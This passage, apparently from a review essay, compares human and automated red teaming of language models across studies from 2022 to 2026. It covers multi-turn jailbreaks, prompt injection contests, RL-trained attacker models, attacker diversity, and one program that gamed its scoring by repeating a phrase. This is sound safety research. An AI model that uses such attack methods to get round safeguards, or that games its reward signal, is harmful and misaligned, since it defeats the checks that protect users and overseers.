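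The distinction between contestants and professionals is also unclear in the Arena. Gray Swan's *Latest News* presents the contest as a search for "the next generation of AI red teamers", and the company invites top performers to do paid testing. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it.

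Gray Swan also runs private arenas, where vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models that lack their usual safeguards. Records from these arenas would be closer to professional work than the public ones, but outside researchers are unlikely to see them because of the agreements. Even for the public contest, Dziemian and colleagues released only 95 successful attacks, all against the open-weight model Qwen. They gave the full data to government institutes in Britain and the United States, and gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones.

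## Tests that compare human and automated prompts on the same models

Crucible's players chose their own methods, so we can't tell from its records whether programs write better attacks than people do. In a more direct test, researchers send human and automated attacks to the same target model and score both by the same rules. They have run several since 2022, but one side usually had an advantage unrelated to the quality of its prompts, such as more turns per conversation or far more people.

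### Model-written questions in 2022

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to attack another. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, and Gopher also generated the questions. The researchers trained a smaller version of Gopher to recognise offensive text and used it to classify the replies.

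At first the researchers only prompted Gopher to continue a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote 500,000 usable questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) got an offensive reply. To raise that rate, they tried adding five earlier questions to the prompt as examples, favouring ones that had drawn offensive replies. They also trained Gopher on successful questions, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for getting offensive replies.

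The human questions came from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a 2021 dataset of conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots. It contains 2,598 questions that open a conversation, and the researchers compared these with the same number from each automated method. They measured difficulty by the share of questions that got an offensive reply, and diversity by word overlap.

One version of the language model Gopher, trained with reinforcement learning, wrote questions about as difficult and as varied as those written by people. Another version got offensive replies to more than 40% of its questions, but the questions had become repetitive.

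Perez and colleagues described human and automated prompts as complementary because they seemed to find different failures. Of the human questions, 36% were offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from versions of Gopher trained with reinforcement learning and 2.3% of those from Gopher without that training. The automated method therefore found more cases in which an inoffensive question got an offensive reply. That is a good reason to use both, although the percentages describe the questions and not how much the resulting failures differed.

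The comparison probably favoured the automated questions. People had written their questions for earlier chatbots, while the trained versions of Gopher were trained against the target itself, with rewards from the same classifier that later scored the results. The comparison also used only opening questions, which left out anything people did later in the conversation. The classifier may have helped the human side, because it was trained on the same human dataset and so may have scored replies to human questions more accurately.

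Replaying old prompts can badly understate what an attacker could do. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a fixed attack template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, while a program that revised its attacks in response to the model succeeded in 75% of cases. For the same reason, a person who can see the model's answers and try again is likely to do better than a replay of their old prompts.

### Professionals with many turns against programs with one

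Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, used live professionals to test four ways of making the small open-weight model Llama 3 8B more resistant to attack. Scale AI assigned at least six experienced red teamers to each defence. Nearly all of them had tested at least three frontier language models before release. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees, and a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity at university. One, however, wrote in a survey afterwards that they had been red teaming for only a few weeks. Li and colleagues do not report what Scale AI paid them.

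The red teamers worked through 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request and could hold a conversation of any length. If the first person succeeded only partly, a second started over without seeing the earlier attempt. A reviewer then checked each claimed success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third red teamer tried. Finally, GPT-4o also had to classify the response as harmful.

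The researchers also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences. The combined figure counts a request as successful if any of the six attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Professionals | Best single program | Six programs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

Against the fourth defence, CYGNET, professionals succeeded on 70.4% of the requests. Its developers had reported that automated attacks never succeeded, but Li and colleagues did not run those attacks and caution against comparing the figures.

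These gaps are large, but the professionals had many turns and every automated attack had only one. About 92% of the professionals' successes took more than one turn. If that share applies to all 685 of their successes across the four defences, they succeeded in a single turn only about 57 times out of a possible 960, or 6%. They would surely have done better than 6% if they had been limited to one message, because they would have tried harder with it. Still, the calculation suggests that much of their advantage came from continuing the conversation.

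Li and colleagues write that readers should not treat the results as a one-to-one comparison or as a declaration that human red teaming is superior. They left out Crescendo, an automated attack that uses several turns, because its code was not yet available. They suggest that a future study limit human red teamers to one turn.

Other differences gave each side some advantages. People could adjust how random the model's answers were, and up to three of them might try the same request. But two of the six programs could inspect the model's internal workings, which people could not do.

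The scoring was somewhat stricter for human attacks, which had to pass GPT-4o as well as a human reviewer who had not written the attack. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the human attacks that reviewers had accepted. It flagged 630 responses to automated attacks as harmful, but people confirmed only 464. Without human review, the automated attacks would have appeared to succeed over a third more often than they did.

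The study shows that professionals could get past defences that looked nearly unbreakable in single-turn tests, but not that programs given the same number of turns would have failed.

The study also allows a rough estimate of professional throughput. Successful attacks on RR took 13.9 minutes on average, and those on DERTA took 12.6. If every failed request used up the full 30 minutes, the totals would be:

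- RR: 124 successes in about 87 hours, or 1.4 per hour
- DERTA: 211 successes in about 59 hours, or 3.6 per hour

Repeat attempts and reviewers' time would lower both rates. The same professionals could therefore appear more than twice as productive against one defence as against another.

A separate test of biological knowledge shows that the time per success can greatly understate the effort involved. The researchers applied *unlearning*, a method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model, and asked red teamers to recover the answers to 43 questions. The red teamers were not biology experts and found 30 minutes too short, so Scale AI removed the limit and stopped the test after 240 hours in total. The red teamers succeeded on 51.2% of the questions, compared with 25.6% for the six programs combined. The average successful submission took 20.5 minutes, but most of the work went into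 failed attempts, so the 22 successes took nearly 11 hours each when all 240 hours are counted.

Scale AI published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts. It withheld many others on biology, chemistry and computer security, and removed all the model's replies. Each record gives the time taken and the red teamer's comments, including other ideas they tried. Few published datasets include such details, but this one omits the failed conversations.

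### A contest against a search program

*The Attacker Moves Second* compares human attackers with a stronger automated attack program on more capable models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The people were entrants in an online contest, not hired professionals. More than 500 competed for a first prize of $8,000 and smaller awards. They attacked AI agents through indirect prompt injection.

The program searched for attacks by having a language model repeatedly revise earlier ones, using the target's responses and a score for each attempt. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The human contest and the program had 29 scenarios in common, each combining a task, a model and sometimes a defence.

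| Attacker | Scenarios in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| All contest participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program | 69% |

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, and the program beat two of them. So the 100% figure is the combined result of a group, which benefits from repeated attempts even if most of its members are unskilled. The program ran only once on each scenario. The researchers expect that it would have done considerably better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot from run to run.

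Even this comparison is difficult, according to the paper's appendix, because contest entrants range from highly skilled to inexperienced, and some submit the same thing repeatedly, perhaps using a script. People would look weak if results were averaged over all entrants, but they look strong if any one entrant's success counts. Success rates per submission were often very low, though they varied by model. With one defence in place, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against a version of GPT-5 Mini, compared with 43.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

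People took fewer queries overall to find their first success, and the best participant needed as few as 50. But each attempt takes a person much longer than it takes a program, so the comparison favours people if it counts queries and the program if it counts hours. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, whereas the program had the same limit in every scenario.

The participants and the program also had different information. Participants did not know which defences they might be facing. When a defence used a detector to screen out attacks, the program received the detector's confidence score and could use it to improve its next attempt. This makes the participants' results more impressive, but it is another reason not to read the gap between 75% and 69%, which is about two scenarios, as a difference in skill.

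### Comparisons from 2026

By 2026, automated attacks had outperformed human ones in at least one comparison. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a red-teaming model that learned by attacking GPT models. On scenarios from the 2025 indirect prompt injection contest, the model had a higher average success rate than human red teamers. The paper notes in a footnote that this result does not make the model universally better than human red teamers.

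The human attacks came from a 2025 dataset. If the targets were newer than the models people had attacked, the test compared old human prompts with a program that could adapt, much like the comparison Perez and colleagues made in 2022. Contest entrants also vary widely in ability, so the result doesn't show how the program would compare with a paid expert who could attack the same models.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) used seven expert red teamers from a specialist company to test a defence for AI agents. They spent 144 hours on the work, at a cost of about $20,000, or roughly $139 an hour. The defence turns untrusted text into an image before the agent reads it, to make hidden instructions less effective. The red teamers wrote attacks and tried them as both text and images. The paper also used automated methods to attack the same kind of system.

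The researchers estimated the worst case in a set of simulated banking tasks by pooling all the attacks that people and programs had found and replaying them against six models. They counted a scenario as compromised if any attack worked. This is a sensible way to test a defence, since a real attacker could use whatever works, but a pooled rate can't show whether people or programs contributed more. People had covered only 42 of the 45 scenarios in the pool, so any success on the other three had to come from a program.

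The most detailed comparison with professionals is still the 2024 test on a small Llama model. Models and automated attackers have improved greatly since then, and none of the success rates above comes from professionals attacking a frontier model released in 2026.

### Why a program repeats what works

A success rate also doesn't measure how many different failures an attacker finds. The version of Gopher that got offensive replies to over 40% of its questions used the word "invisible" in 78% of all the questions it asked. It had learned that asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well.

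A program rewarded only for successful attacks will favour a single approach, because repeating its best attack earns the most reward. Suppose it knows three kinds of attack, which succeed 40%, 30% and 10% of the time. It succeeds on about 27% of its attempts if it divides them equally among the three, but on 40% if it uses only the best one. A red team, however, would want to know about all three weaknesses.

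A common training method, *group-relative policy optimization*, makes the process easy to follow. The program writes a group of attacks for the same goal, and each gets a reward *r* of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then uses each attack's advantage:

advantage = (*r* − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If four of 16 attacks succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes wording like the successes more likely and wording like the failures less likely. Four copies of one successful attack have the same total advantage as four different successful attacks.

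Perez and colleagues limited the problem by penalising Gopher for moving too far from how it originally wrote. A weight, α, set the balance between this penalty and the reward. At an α of 0.4, the questions were about as varied and difficult as the human ones, but at 0.3 Gopher kept using the word "invisible". A small change in one setting can affect whether a program seems as creative as people or much less so.

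*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes another remedy, a 2024 method by Beutel, Xiao and colleagues that directly rewards attacks for differing from past attempts. In the example above, suppose a repeat of an earlier success earned only a quarter of the usual reward. Switching to a new attack that works 30% of the time would then earn an average of 0.3 per attempt, compared with 0.1 for repeating the 40% attack.

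A diversity reward works only as well as the score used to measure diversity, and adding one can destabilize training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, an April 2026 paper by NVIDIA researchers, reports that a diversity reward sometimes produced more varied attacks and more successes on unfamiliar goals, but in other runs training collapsed and produced a very poor attacker.

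### A general-purpose attacker

NVIDIA's researchers wanted a program that could pursue any goal a person describes in ordinary language, such as getting a model to write malware. They used a large language model to turn each goal into specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a scoring guide. They then used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to write attacks.

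The trained model succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goal it had practised, compared with 33.89% for the same model without this training. It succeeded 29.35% of the time on goals it had not seen in training, compared with 20.87% without it. The second gain is much smaller, but it better indicates how the attacker would handle a new kind of harm. Some unfamiliar goals had a success rate of zero because the large model had changed their details so much that the attacks were aimed at something else.

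Success was also judged differently for the two rates. For familiar goals, a language model judged the attacks using the generated scoring guides, so the attacker faced the kind of scoring it had trained on. For unfamiliar goals, the researchers used the automatic detectors in NVIDIA's tool garak, which can miss a success that takes an unexpected form.

On average, successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more diverse than those from the best of the trained models. But among the trained models, the more successful ones also tended to produce more diverse attacks, so success and diversity don't always conflict. The automated version of PersonaTeaming also increased both when it used generated expert personas. Neither experiment included human red teamers.

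### How much diversity an attacker loses

An experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an attacker became less diverse when it trained alongside a defender. In a November 2026 study, Tava set out to reproduce that result and measured the loss of variety during training more closely. This was not an independent check, because Tava has a Microsoft address and two of the earlier authors had helped write Microsoft's account of testing 100 AI products.

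Each of three runs started with an attacker based on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B and a smaller defender, Phi-4-mini. Each run lasted 12 rounds, and each round had two training updates for the attacker and one for the defender. The attacker received a reward only when an attack succeeded. The three attackers generated 110,592 attacks in total during training.

To measure variety, Tava had each attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and compared their embeddings. One request lacked enough valid attacks, which left 25. The measure is:

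diversity retention = average distance between attacks on the same request after training ÷ the same average before training

A value of 1 means no loss. Before the experiment, Tava decided to count diversity as reduced only if the value and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 while the attacker remained effective. This table gives the results after 12 rounds. First-try success is the share of the 26 requests for which the first attack worked against the original defender.

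| Run | Diversity retention | 95% interval | First-try success before training | First-try success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.57–0.70 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.54–0.68 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.57–0.70 | 0% | 77% |

The attackers lost nearly 40% of their variety while becoming far more successful. In two runs, however, the attacks became more varied at first, and none of the runs met the criterion after four or eight rounds. A team that stopped training early might therefore see no loss.

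The result is less certain than the intervals suggest. Tava ended training partly for budget reasons, after seeing that the latest results in all three runs had fallen below the threshold, and acknowledges that stopping then could make the intervals too optimistic. The runs also shared one small set of requests, and Tava never used the larger sets reserved for a final test.

The length of the attacks may explain part of the loss in diversity. The attacks grew longer in every run, and long texts tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, diversity retention rose to between 0.68 and 0.72. The upper ends of the intervals for these values were above 0.75 but below 1, so some diversity was probably lost, though the loss may have been smaller.

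The kinds of attack also changed during training, with hypothetical and fictional requests rising from 14% of successful attacks early on to 63% near the end. By the last update, their share was 79% in one run and 32% in another, which suggests that chance affects which approach an attacker ends up using most. A program assigned these labels from the embeddings, and nobody checked them by hand.

The study compares each attacker with an earlier version of itself, not with people. People can be repetitive too, as Anthropic's crowdworkers were in 2022. A trained program may have lost 40% of its variety and still be more varied than a group of people paid per task. Nobody has yet compared the variety of trained programs with that of professionals.

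### The case for keeping people

The best-supported reason to keep people involved is that they can check whether an attack really succeeded. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, one program found that repeating a phrase many times made a model more likely to echo it. This earned a high score but revealed little about the defence being tested, so the researchers checked all the attacks by hand. Reviewers also removed 166 false alarms from Scale AI's automated results. These cases support employing human reviewers, but the reviewers need not be the people who write the prompts.

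Researchers often say that people are better than programs at finding new kinds of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues write that manual red teaming "remains critical for surfacing new attack vectors and vulnerabilities", but give no data to support this. The claim is plausible because a program that learns from a judge gets better only at producing what the judge detects. The classifier that judged Gopher's chatbot was built to detect offensive language, so Perez and colleagues had to set up separate tests for leaked personal information and bias against particular groups. People had to think of those harms before a program could test for them. The general-purpose attacker makes that step easier, but a person still has to specify the goal.

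None of the comparisons between people and programs tested the ability to find new kinds of harm, because each fixed the harm in advance. Scale AI's professionals worked from 240 written requests, and the contest entrants had to trigger particular actions. To test this ability, researchers would have to let both people and programs choose which harms to look for, then count the serious failures that fit no existing category. Chouldechova and colleagues quote Anthropic describing red teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative evaluation. If so, a comparison of success rates would miss people's most useful discoveries.

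The evidence that people have a better sense of context is mostly anecdotal. Li and colleagues found that automated attacks had particular trouble with harassment and bullying, which depend heavily on wording and social meaning, but only 21 of the 240 requests were of this kind. Several red teamers also complained that the defended models refused harmless questions, and one wrote that as a user they would not want any of them. The success rates did not measure this problem, and a program rewarded for eliciting harmful answers would not have been designed to report it.

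There is even less evidence about realism. People may well be better judges of whether a prompt sounds like something a real user would write, but none of these studies asked raters to judge the realism of human and automated prompts without knowing their source.

### The case for relying on automation

The evidence that automation scales better is much stronger. A person would need more than 20,000 hours to write 500,000 questions at two and a half minutes each, while Gopher's first attempt needed only a one-sentence prompt. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) repeats a common argument that manual work is slow, expensive and difficult to scale. Li and colleagues describe their human testing as orders of magnitude more expensive than the automated attacks.

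Some automated methods, however, require a lot of computation. GCG, one of the six that Scale AI ran, can send a model 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce one short string of text. Reviewing the results takes additional work.

The same review says that people may test inconsistently and overlook some kinds of attack. That is true of the human datasets described so far, but programs have the same problem. Tava's three attackers started from the same model and ended with different preferences, and the search program's results varied from run to run. Researchers can repeat a test's prompts exactly only if they have a saved list, whether a person or a program wrote it.

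Professionals had far higher success rates than automated methods in 2024, contest entrants as a group did better in 2025, and *GPT-Red* reported a higher rate for automation in 2026. These results are consistent with automated methods catching up as the language models behind them improve, but the studies differ too much in people, targets and rules to establish a trend.

In research on image classifiers, algorithms that needed little computation soon found attacks far more reliably than people could, but in computer security, people still devise most new attacks and use programs as tools. In 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* placed language models closer to computer security, because its human attackers were still often more successful than its programs. If *GPT-Red*'s result holds up in tests against professionals, that judgment will need revising, at least for attacks with a fixed goal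 and a clear test of success.

Even then, a higher success rate would not show that a developer could do without human red teamers, and none of these papers makes that claim. Perez and colleagues presented their program as a complement to manual testing, and the 2026 review favours combining automation with human oversight. A program that beats professionals at reaching a stated goal could take over much of the work of writing variations for a test set. Someone would still have to choose the goals, and no one has compared people and programs at that task.
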